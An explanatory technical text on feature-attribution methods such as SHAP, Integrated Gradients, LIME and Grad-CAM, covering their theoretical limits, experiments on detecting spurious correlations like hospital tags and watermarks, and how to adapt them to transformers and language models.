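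One way to choose is to ask which further property makes sense for the data. Proportionality, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use in another proof, requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Suppose a model outputs the amount by which two payments together exceed 3, or 0 if they don't, and the payments are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients divides the output of 1 proportionally, into 1/4 and 3/4, while Shapley values give 1/2 each.

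Proportional credit makes sense for two amounts of money, but much less for an age and a blood pressure. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the property looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best method exists. Shapley values suit features that are either present or absent, such as words, because halfway values of these features mean nothing.

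### Explanations as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows, without using axioms, that eight explanation methods all fit a linear model to the network near one input. The methods differ in how they vary the input (the neighbourhood) and how they measure the linear model's error (the loss). The loss can compare the two models' outputs (squared error) or their derivatives (gradient matching).

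| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise of a fixed size | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | Gaussian noise of a fixed size | Squared error |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | The whole input times a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
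| Gradient times input | The whole input times a factor close to 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Masks weighted by LIME's kernel | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | Masks weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature at a time | Squared error |

Grad-CAM doesn't fit this scheme.

The paper's "no free lunch" theorem holds because a linear model can't match a nonlinear one everywhere. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least the distance between the network and the best linear model. For the minimum function at (1, 3), the plain gradient gives the linear model x₁, which is exact wherever x₁ is the smaller feature. At (3, 1), this model predicts 3, but the correct output is 1.

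The same effect appears when researchers test explanations. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates a country's life expectancy from 20 features, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, this should barely change the output. Methods based on masks or scaling did best when the researchers set the features to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise. The best-performing method depended largely on the alteration, as Picard and colleagues also found for images.

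Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that returns the network's weights when the network is linear. For continuous features, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this. The others return each weight times the feature's value, although Integrated Gradients returns the weights if the user leaves out the final multiplication. For on-off features, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion. For features with several discrete values, they find none of the eight methods suitable and advise designing a new one.

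This is too strict as a general rule because it rules out methods that measure contribution rather than sensitivity, but it is useful to someone who wants to know about sensitivity. The paper's other advice, to pick the neighbourhood that matches the changes of interest, applies to everyone.

### Why an attribution can fail to predict a change

Consider a model with one feature and the output sin(πx), at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The output is zero at both points, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of zero. But the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1, so a small increase in x lowers the output sharply. Completeness ties the attribution to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which can be unrelated to how the output changes near the input.

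Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this observation into a theorem. They consider a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The method is complete. It is also linear in a limited sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function.
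- The feature can vary within an interval around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside this interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour inside the interval with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attributions is reliably better than guessing at telling a rising model from a falling one. The rule's worst-case probability of being right on rising models and its worst-case probability of being right on falling models add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin flip.

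The proof constructs models that differ in the way the user cares about but have the same attribution. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the user wants to know how the model behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. Model A rises from 0 to 0.4 at x = 0.9, then has a slope of +1. Model B rises from 0 to 0.6 at x = 0.9, then has a slope of −1. Both output 0.5 at x = 1, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP give 0.5 for both. The plain gradient gives +1 for A and −1 for B, which is correct for small changes. The same construction can also produce two models that behave identically near the input but have completely different attributions.

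A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the model doesn't use the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made the second mistake by treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that case, because it requires features with more than a few possible values and each criterion is either on or off. The warning still applies, because a criterion's effects can average out to zero if it helps in some combinations and harms in others.

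The researchers also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets, with 20 examples per network. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and used each method to judge whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images, so switching to gradients is not a general solution.

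The paper's remedy is to define the task precisely and then query the model directly. To find out whether an output depends on a watermark, for example, a user can change the watermark's pixels many times and record the outputs. In the paper's ten-pixel example, the user wants to detect whether varying the pixels by up to 5% changes the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect the dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

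The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. At the same rate, one pixel needs about five runs and 20 pixels need about 200 million. It takes only two runs to answer the narrower question of whether the score changes when a particular clean patch replaces the whole watermark.

### Rankings of correlated features

Ranking features by their importance across a dataset raises a separate difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful (it follows the model), stable (it survives retraining) and complete (it orders every feature without ties) at once. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up.

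The proof starts with two features that carry nearly the same information. One training run can produce a model that relies mostly on the first feature, and another can produce an equally good model that relies mostly on the second. A faithful ranking must put the first feature ahead for one model and behind for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same for both models either is wrong for one of them or declares a tie.

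The paper's example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Either feature can be the main factor in about half of 20 training runs, so the reason a lender gives for refusing a loan may depend on the random seed. In a survey of 77 public datasets, rankings changed this way in 68%. The effect varies with the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, which add trees one after another, the basic formula for the ratio between the two features' importances is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation, which gives 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and 5.3 at 0.9. In random forests, whose trees are independent, the importances become more equal as the number of trees grows.

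The proposed solution, DASH, trains at least 25 models and averages their SHAP importances. DASH reduces reversals to below 1% and reports interchangeable features as tied. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to learn which features carry information about the outcome, but it is the wrong explanation for an applicant refused by one particular model, because that model may really have relied on income. Rankings that change with retraining aren't evidence that SHAP misdescribed any of the models. Hwang and colleagues found a different problem, in which explanations changed while the model stayed the same.

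### What a practitioner may still infer

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst models in a very large class, but training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. They say that the structure of real data or of the training process might make attributions more informative than the theorem guarantees.

The problem also occurs in simple models. For one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random, the paper proves that the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. The formula is artificial, so the experiments on trained networks are better evidence. Those experiments used mostly small networks and changed single pixels or columns, so they don't show that a map is uninformative about whole regions of a photograph. But given their results, anyone who uses SHAP or Integrated Gradients to advise a person which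 way to change a feature needs to show that the advice is reliable.

The theorem does not change what the attributions mean. Integrated Gradients and SHAP still correctly divide the difference between the model's output and a baseline output according to their own rules, and their axioms support some firm conclusions.

| Result | Justified conclusion | Unjustified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A plain gradient of +2 | A small enough increase in the feature raises the output | A large increase also raises it |
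| A nonzero attribution from Integrated Gradients or exact SHAP, fixed baseline | The output depends on the feature for at least some inputs | Raising the feature would raise the output |
| An attribution of zero from either method | The feature gets no share of this difference from the baseline | The model ignores the feature |
| A drop of 0.3 under occlusion | Replacing the feature with this value lowers the output by 0.3 | Any other replacement would do the same |
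| Income ranked above a closely correlated feature | This model gives income more weight | Income would still rank higher after retraining |

The second row follows from the dummy axiom and is the most useful one for debugging. If a patient's ID number gets a clearly nonzero attribution, the model uses the ID. Very small values are weaker evidence, because too few steps or samples can produce them by accident. If the attribution is zero, the model may still use the ID, and the user has to change the number and rerun the model to find out.

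## Which method finds which fault in a model

Two early experiments suggested that explanation methods would make good debugging tools. In one, LIME's inventors deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier had mislabelled two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 suggested that it used the snow. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same photographs, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

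The Grad-CAM paper describes a VGG-16 network trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 image-search results for each. The network did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy on a more gender-balanced test. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network classified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers counted the people in the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the balanced test rose to 90%.

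In both experiments, the signal was visible in the pictures people inspected, and the classifier's mistakes already hinted at it. The heatmaps marked faces and hairstyles, but the pattern of mistakes and the head count were needed to show that gender was the problem. The husky study also had no comparison group that looked again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time to think.

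### Four kinds of fault

A spurious signal is only one kind of fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by where they arise and tested attribution methods on four of them.

| Fault | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious signal | Training data | Every bird appears against the sky |
| Mislabelled examples | Training data | Some bird photographs have the label "dog" |
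| Damaged weights | The network | A software error resets a layer to random values |
| Unfamiliar input | Use | A dog-breed classifier receives a breed that wasn't in its training data |

The tests covered 15 methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP, but not Grad-CAM. The two tests of faulty training data used a convolutional network that distinguished birds from dogs.

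To plant a spurious signal, the researchers placed every bird on a sky background and every dog on a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified empty skies and empty forests correctly 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds, and a good map should mark them. The researchers compared each method's map with a reference map that marked the whole background and nothing else, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

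A second reference weighted the background by each method's own map of the empty scene. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this reference, and the highest score went to a variant that had nearly failed the first comparison. The researchers conclude that attribution methods can identify a spurious background. This conclusion is fair for most of the methods, but the second reference is partly circular, because a high score mainly means that adding an animal hardly changed the map.

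For the second fault, they mislabelled 10% of the training images. They then compared two maps of the same image, one from a network trained with its correct label and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps offered little help in finding the mislabelled images. This makes sense because a map shows which pixels influenced a score and contains no information about the correct label. For example, a network can memorize a bird as a "dog" using the bird's own pixels, so its map can still highlight the bird.

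To simulate damaged weights, the researchers reset the layers of VGG-16 to random values one by one, starting with the last. Maps from guided backpropagation and several other methods that alter the backward pass hardly changed, so these methods can't reveal this fault. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did better. The test also serves as a check on explanation methods.

To test unfamiliar inputs, researchers explained small pictures of clothing using a network trained on clothing and others trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. With Integrated Gradients, the similarity between the clothing network's maps and the others' was about 0.7, but their pixel rankings had a correlation very close to zero. The maps would look much the same to a person, even though the networks responded to different pixels. A normal-looking map is therefore no evidence that a network recognises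 its input.

### Testers who judged by the predictions

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of them with machine-learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated each classifier's readiness for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

The testers firmly rejected a classifier trained on random labels, one with a reset last layer, and one that was given unfamiliar breeds. They mostly cited the wrong predictions rather than the maps, which was sensible because labelling a pug "beagle" is reason enough to reject a classifier. They needed the maps only to judge a classifier that relied on backgrounds. The photographs they saw had those same backgrounds, so its predictions showed little sign of the fault.

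| Maps shown | Average rating of a sound classifier | Average rating of the classifier that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the testers rated the faulty classifier much lower than the sound one, although some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher. The overall conclusion that people relied mainly on predictions doesn't reflect this difference. The researchers add that their testers could judge the predictions because dog breeds are familiar. In a field they knew nothing about, they might have paid more attention to the maps.

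### When nobody knows what to look for

The researchers in these experiments knew where the fault was, but an engineer who receives a finished network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks that estimated bone age from hand radiographs, graded arthritis in knee radiographs, or identified dog breeds. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

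To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The score was the share of these images that switched to the class associated with the signal. They considered a network faulty if it had a score above 0.85, and sound if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

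They then used three measures of reliability, all based on structural similarity for the attribution methods:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty network's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and the sound network's maps of an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because the faulty network's map then looks normal.
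- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image that contains the signal. A high value is bad, because the sound network then appears to use the signal too.

The table gives the results for the hospital tag on hand radiographs.

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
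| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

All four methods marked the tag when it was in the image. For the blurred background, the known-signal values fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so even someone who suspected blur would have learned little from the maps. Guided backpropagation marked the tag most clearly but scored worst on the other two measures.

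The paper describes cause-for-concern values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so for three of the methods the faulty network's maps did differ from the sound network's. But an engineer with a faulty network has no sound one to compare it with, and a map of an untagged hand can't highlight a tag, so the researchers' conclusion that these maps give no usable warning still holds.

The false alarms are more worrying. On dog photographs with a tag, the plain gradient's map matched the ideal tag-only map slightly better for a sound network (0.76) than for one that used the tag (0.71).

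TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, and it rarely raised false alarms. It had difficulty detecting reliance on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores for faulty and sound networks didn't differ significantly. A user who doesn't think to test the tag therefore won't learn from TCAV that the network relies on it. ACE finds candidate concepts automatically, but its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

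The third type of explanation, training-point ranking, uses influence functions to estimate how much the network's error on a test image would change if a particular training image counted for more. When the network was faulty and the test image had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images had the tag too. But the user has to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top-ranked training images have in common.

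In the accompanying study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned only half the groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound classifier, not warned | Sound classifier, warned | Faulty classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
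| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty classifier. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and training-point ranking led to the same rating for the sound classifier. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. TCAV probably helped because its scores are labelled with concepts, and a high bar next to the word "tag" is easier to act on than a bright patch in a map.

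A poor explanation may be worse than none. In one experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who saw uninformative explanations became worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

### False alarms from conspicuous features

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps mark a feature because the network learned to use it or because it stands out. They trained networks on three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so the watermark did not help predict the label. In the third, no photograph had it.

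The first version produced a shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.92 on photographs like those it was trained on, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, and compared the average attribution in the watermark's area with the average over the whole image. For all three kinds of network, the ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Among networks trained on the first two versions, whether the watermark was informative explained 2% to 3%. Even a simple edge detector gave similar maps. Someone who looked at the maps would have suspected that all three kinds of network used a shortcut, but only one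 did.

However, not every highlighted watermark in this study was a mistake by the method. The network trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half of them had a watermark, so the watermark did affect its output. A map that highlights it may therefore be faithful, even though the network never learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues also dropped the signs of the attributions, which might have distinguished a watermark that consistently raises the "dog" score from one that merely disturbs the network.

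The researchers tested one type of network with default settings, and left out Grad-CAM, LIME and TCAV. Part of the effect probably occurs because some methods multiply by pixel values. When the researchers stored bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, the pictures looked the same, but Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area got without the watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained on watermarked images.

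An earlier experiment by He, Chen and colleagues, in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), supports attribution. They kept the picture the same and changed the network. They continued training a classifier until a small trigger pattern made it predict a chosen class, saving the network at regular intervals. For each saved version, they recorded the probability of the chosen class and the share of the trigger that the map's top 10% of pixels covered. In one example, the correlation between the two was 0.979 for the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME. Integrated Gradients was among the methods that did well overall.

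The two studies are compatible. A correlation measures whether the map changes along with the network, not how strongly the map marked the trigger at the start. A map can mark a conspicuous pattern before the network uses it, then mark it more strongly afterward. It is therefore safer to compare a suspicious map with one from a network that can't have learned the shortcut, such as a copy trained without the tag, than to interpret the map on its own.

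### Searching through many maps

People who inspect saliency maps one at a time can easily miss a signal that occurs in few images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful regions and summarizes the attributions for each kind of region in a table. These tables exposed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images, both in altered ImageNet photographs and in a second dataset.

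People can't see some signals even in a perfect map, such as the differences that let a network predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) replaces visual inspection with statistics, using correlations between rankings of attributions to find regions that may be linked to an attribute such as sex.

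SpRAy, an older method, clusters the heatmaps of a whole dataset so that a person can inspect each cluster for a suspicious pattern. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the spurious pattern. Both conditions are common in medical data.

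All of these methods depend on attributions, so they can also pick out regions that are merely conspicuous. To address this, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) first groups maps to find regions with recurring patterns, then intervenes on those regions and measures whether the network's performance changes.

### Working through a suspected hospital tag

Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of the condition of the lungs, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose an engineer has a network that estimates bone age from hand radiographs and wants to know whether it also relies on such markers.

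1. Scan the heatmaps. The engineer picks random radiographs from every predicted class, including some mistakes, and maps the score of the predicted class. A tag can show up only if it is in the image and the map is for the class it goes with. If the tag is smaller than one of Grad-CAM's cells, a pixel-level method is more likely to show it.
2. Form a hypothesis. If several "pre-puberty" maps mark the corner with the tag, the hypothesis is that the tag raises the "pre-puberty" score. The engineer then counts how often the tag occurs in each class of the training data. If it is equally common in all of them, the network had little reason to learn it, and the bright corner is probably a false alarm.
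3. Test the hypothesis with TCAV. The engineer pastes the tag onto 50 radiographs from all classes, in varying positions, and uses the same radiographs without the tag as the negative set, so that the two sets differ only in the tag. A second concept made with a different piece of text shows whether the network responds to this tag or to any lettering.
4. Add the tag and measure the change. Suppose the network assigns 400 untagged radiographs to other age groups, and 352 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added. The spurious score is 0.88, above the threshold of 0.85. If a blank rectangle of the same size and brightness switches only 20 of them, the content of the tag is responsible, not the bright patch.
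5. Remove the tag. The engineer fills in the tag on real "pre-puberty" radiographs and records the class score as well as the label. The bones may be enough to keep the label unchanged even if the score falls sharply, so an unchanged label doesn't clear the network.

Step 4 provides the strongest evidence because it measures the fault directly. It takes one extra forward pass per image, so an engineer who already suspects the tag can start there. The heatmaps are useful for deciding what to test.

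*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) shows why an intervention on the image should be trusted over a saliency map when the two disagree. One saliency map seemed to show that a network recognised a tennis racket without using the person in the photograph. But the network no longer detected the racket after the researchers removed the person, and it still detected one after they removed the racket. Across photographs that contained both, hiding the people changed the prediction 63% of the time.

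A test on unedited photographs confirmed the fault. The network detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in those without. The engineer can likewise compare accuracy on unedited radiographs with and without the tag, in case the network was reacting to traces of the editing.

If the engineer tries to repair the network by covering every tag with a black rectangle, and most tags are on "pre-puberty" images, the rectangle becomes the new spurious signal. Plumb and colleagues add and remove objects to make the object and the label independent, and they try to make traces of editing equally common in both classes. In one example with 200 images, 90 contain both objects, 90 contain neither, 10 contain only the first, and 10 contain only the second. Their method adds edited images until each of the four groups has 90. After retraining, the engineer should repeat steps 4 and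 5.

Delzer and Bender compared several ways to correct such networks and found that methods based on explanations generally did better. The most consistent one adds counterfactual images, which are training images changed slightly to flip the network's prediction. They warn that the validation data often contain too few exceptions, such as "pre-puberty" hands without a tag, to show reliably which correction worked best.

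The same approach works for text. *UNMASK* (2026) starts with training examples that contain a suspected cue but have a label that contradicts it. If a director's name usually occurs in positive film reviews, it collects negative reviews that mention the director and checks whether the classifier calls them positive more often than other negative reviews. Only cues that pass this test go on to the more resource-intensive step of rewriting the texts.

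### Faults that call for other tools

To find mislabelled data, ranking the training images by self-influence is a better choice than a map. Self-influence estimates how much a training image affects the network's error on that image. It tends to be high for a mislabelled image because its label conflicts with the rest of the data, so the network can learn the label only from that image. In a small test with 50 mislabelled images, Adebayo and colleagues had to check an average of 11% of the training set in order of self-influence, whereas a random order would take about half. A person still has to look at each candidate, since unusual but correctly labelled images can also score high.

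Training images can also reveal a signal that is missing from the image being examined. Suppose a network has learned that a coloured patch means "cat" and then misclassifies a cat without the patch. Grad-CAM can't highlight the missing patch in that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) maps the training images instead. For each training image, the method compares the weight changes that would reduce the network's error on that image with those that would reduce its error on the test image. It then differentiates this similarity with respect to the training image's pixels. The resulting map can mark the patch in the photographs from which the network learned to use it. The method is promising, but the evidence so far comes from its inventors, and a person still has to recognise that the patch is spurious.

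An engineer can detect damaged weights without an explanation method by storing the network's outputs for a few dozen images and comparing them with the new outputs after every update. This detects a reset layer in seconds. For unfamiliar inputs, the engineer can first check whether the images were prepared the same way as the training data, because a different brightness scale can make ordinary images unfamiliar to the network. A detector can then test directly whether an input is unfamiliar by comparing its activations with those of the training images.

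The hardest case is still a spurious signal that nobody suspects. An ordinary test set won't reveal it if the test images come from the same source as the training images and contain the same signal. Images from a different hospital can reveal it, because the signal will often be absent there or go with different labels. In the watermark experiment, the drop from 0.92 to 0.79 exposed the shortcut without any map. A drop like that doesn't identify the signal, but it gives the engineer a reason to look for one and a set of misclassified images to start with.

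## Applying the methods to transformers and language models

Most of the experiments described so far used convolutional networks or tabular data. Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image classifiers, work on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. A vision transformer cuts the image into equal squares called patches and treats each patch as a token (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025, *Disentangling Visual Transformers*).

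The network turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and usually adds information about the token's position. Each layer then updates the tokens in two steps. Attention mixes in information from other tokens, and a small network processes each token separately. Image and sentence classifiers often add a classification token, whose final state alone determines the class scores. A language model such as Llama instead computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats.

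### Gradients and baselines for text

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so gradient methods differentiate with respect to the token embeddings. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,096 derivatives per token. A plain gradient map can use the norm of these derivatives as the token's score. For Integrated Gradients, the token's score is the sum of its 4,096 signed attributions, which preserves completeness. If a word is split into several tokens, their scores can be summed in the same way.

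No token corresponds to a black pixel, so the user has to choose a new baseline. An embedding of zeros is simple, but it may match nothing the network saw in training. Networks normally ignore the padding token, which fills unused space in a batch of texts, so its embedding may be arbitrary. A mask token is a better choice for models such as BERT, which learned to fill in masked words, but many text generators have no such token. Sarpong and Commey also list a paraphrase as a possible reference, which suits questions about wording because both texts have the same meaning. Any baseline should keep the input's classification token and other markers, so that the attributions cover only the words.

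A small sentence classifier shows how much these choices matter. It gives each word one number for sentiment and one for negation: (0, 0) for "plot", (0, 1) for "not" and (2, 0) for "good". If s is the sum of the sentiment numbers and n the sum of the negation numbers, the score for "positive" is

s × (1 − 1.5n)

"Plot good" scores 2 and "plot not good" scores −1. The table explains the second score. The padding token in the fourth row has the embedding (0.5, 0).

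| Method | plot | not | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Occlusion, deleting one word | 0 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | −0.125 | −2.75 | 0.375 | −2.5 |
| Shapley values, deleting words | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

This classifier adds the embeddings, so the plain gradient is (−0.5, −3) for every word and can't rank them. With padding as the baseline, even the neutral word "plot" gets a nonzero attribution. Three padding tokens score 1.5, so the classifier rates an empty text as fairly positive. Running the baseline through the network would have revealed this problem.

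The methods also disagree about "good". Deleting the word raises the score from −1 to 0, so occlusion counts it as negative. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values include this negative effect, but also the word's positive effect when "not" is weak or absent. Treating "not good" as one unit removes the disagreement, because occlusion and Shapley values both give the phrase −1.

The same problem occurs in real reviews. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Several methods marked "positive" or nearby words but missed the words that reversed its meaning. A reader who saw only the highlighted word could conclude that the model had misread the review.

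*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares three methods on DistilBERT, a small language model, trained here to classify film reviews. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while Kernel SHAP gave noisier results that varied with the background data. Kancharla judged faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted words seemed plausible, so the comparison is better evidence of how readable the explanations are than of which words the model relied on.

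### Turning patches back into a map

Pixel gradients work on a vision transformer without changes, but Grad-CAM must be adapted because the network has no convolutional feature maps. ViT-B/16 divides a 224-pixel image into 14 by 14 patches, which gives 196 patch tokens plus a classification token, each a vector of 768 numbers. The user drops the classification token and arranges the patch tokens in their original grid. The values at each of the 768 vector positions then form a 14 by 14 feature map, and the usual Grad-CAM steps apply.

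Choosing the wrong layer can produce a blank heatmap. After the last attention step, the patch tokens no longer affect the classification token. If the class scores depend only on that token, their derivatives with respect to those patch tokens are all zero. The user therefore has to use the patch tokens from before the last attention step. Transformers that average the patch tokens to classify the image don't have this problem.

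The heatmap is also weaker evidence of which part of the image the prediction depends on than it is for a convolutional network. Attention mixes information across the whole image, as Jeanneret and colleagues point out, so by the later layers a patch token over the dog may contain information about the book. Covering the highlighted patches and running the network again tests whether the prediction depends on them.

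### Removing words, sentences and documents

LIME and SHAP can treat each word as a feature, but the computation they need grows quickly with text length. For a 500-word text, estimating SHAP values from 20 random feature orderings takes about 10,000 passes through the model, and each pass takes longer on a longer text. If the text is grouped into 25 sentences, with each sentence as a feature, SHAP needs only about 500 passes.

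Exact Shapley values can be practical when the features are whole documents, because a system that retrieves ten documents to answer a question has only 1,024 possible combinations of them. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME took an average of 28.7 seconds per query with ten documents, including the time to generate the answer. In a faithfulness test with five documents, LIME and the Shapley-based methods performed about equally well. LIME is therefore a reasonable first choice if the user only needs to know which documents mattered.

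Compute can limit which methods are feasible for larger studies. An earlier comparison of models' decisions with their explanations used SHAP and covered only about 100 examples. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME to extend the comparison to tens of thousands.

Deleting words also produces broken sentences, and the model may react to the bad grammar as well as the missing information. ReAgent, another perturbation method, uses a second language model to suggest replacements that fit the sentence. The resulting text is more natural, but a replacement can add new evidence. For example, if "terrible" replaces "good", the change in the model's output reflects the added negative opinion as well as the loss of the positive one.

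### What to explain in generated text

Users of these methods pick a class to explain when the model is a classifier, but with a language model they have to choose which part of the output to explain. The simplest target is the logit or log-probability of one next token. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used the first token of the answer. This works when the answer to a biology question is "leaves", but not when it begins "The answer is", because many different answers would start with the same word.

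The second option is the probability of a whole answer. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed from the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. The answer has to stay fixed while the prompt changes, as in the tests in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). If the model wrote a new answer for every altered prompt, the scores would refer to different texts. The total can obscure which tokens depended on the prompt. For example, once a model has written the first half of "Canberra", the second half is almost certain whatever the prompt contains.

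The third option is to explain the difference between two answers' logits. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, with a logit of 14 for "Sydney" and 12 for "Canberra". The word "city" in the prompt adds 3 to both logits, and a mention of the Opera House adds 2.5 to "Sydney" and 0.5 to "Canberra". An explanation of the "Sydney" logit alone would rank "city" first. In the difference, "city" cancels out and the Opera House accounts for the whole gap of 2. The difference is usually the best target when explaining a mistake, because the user wants to know why the wrong answer scored higher than the right one.

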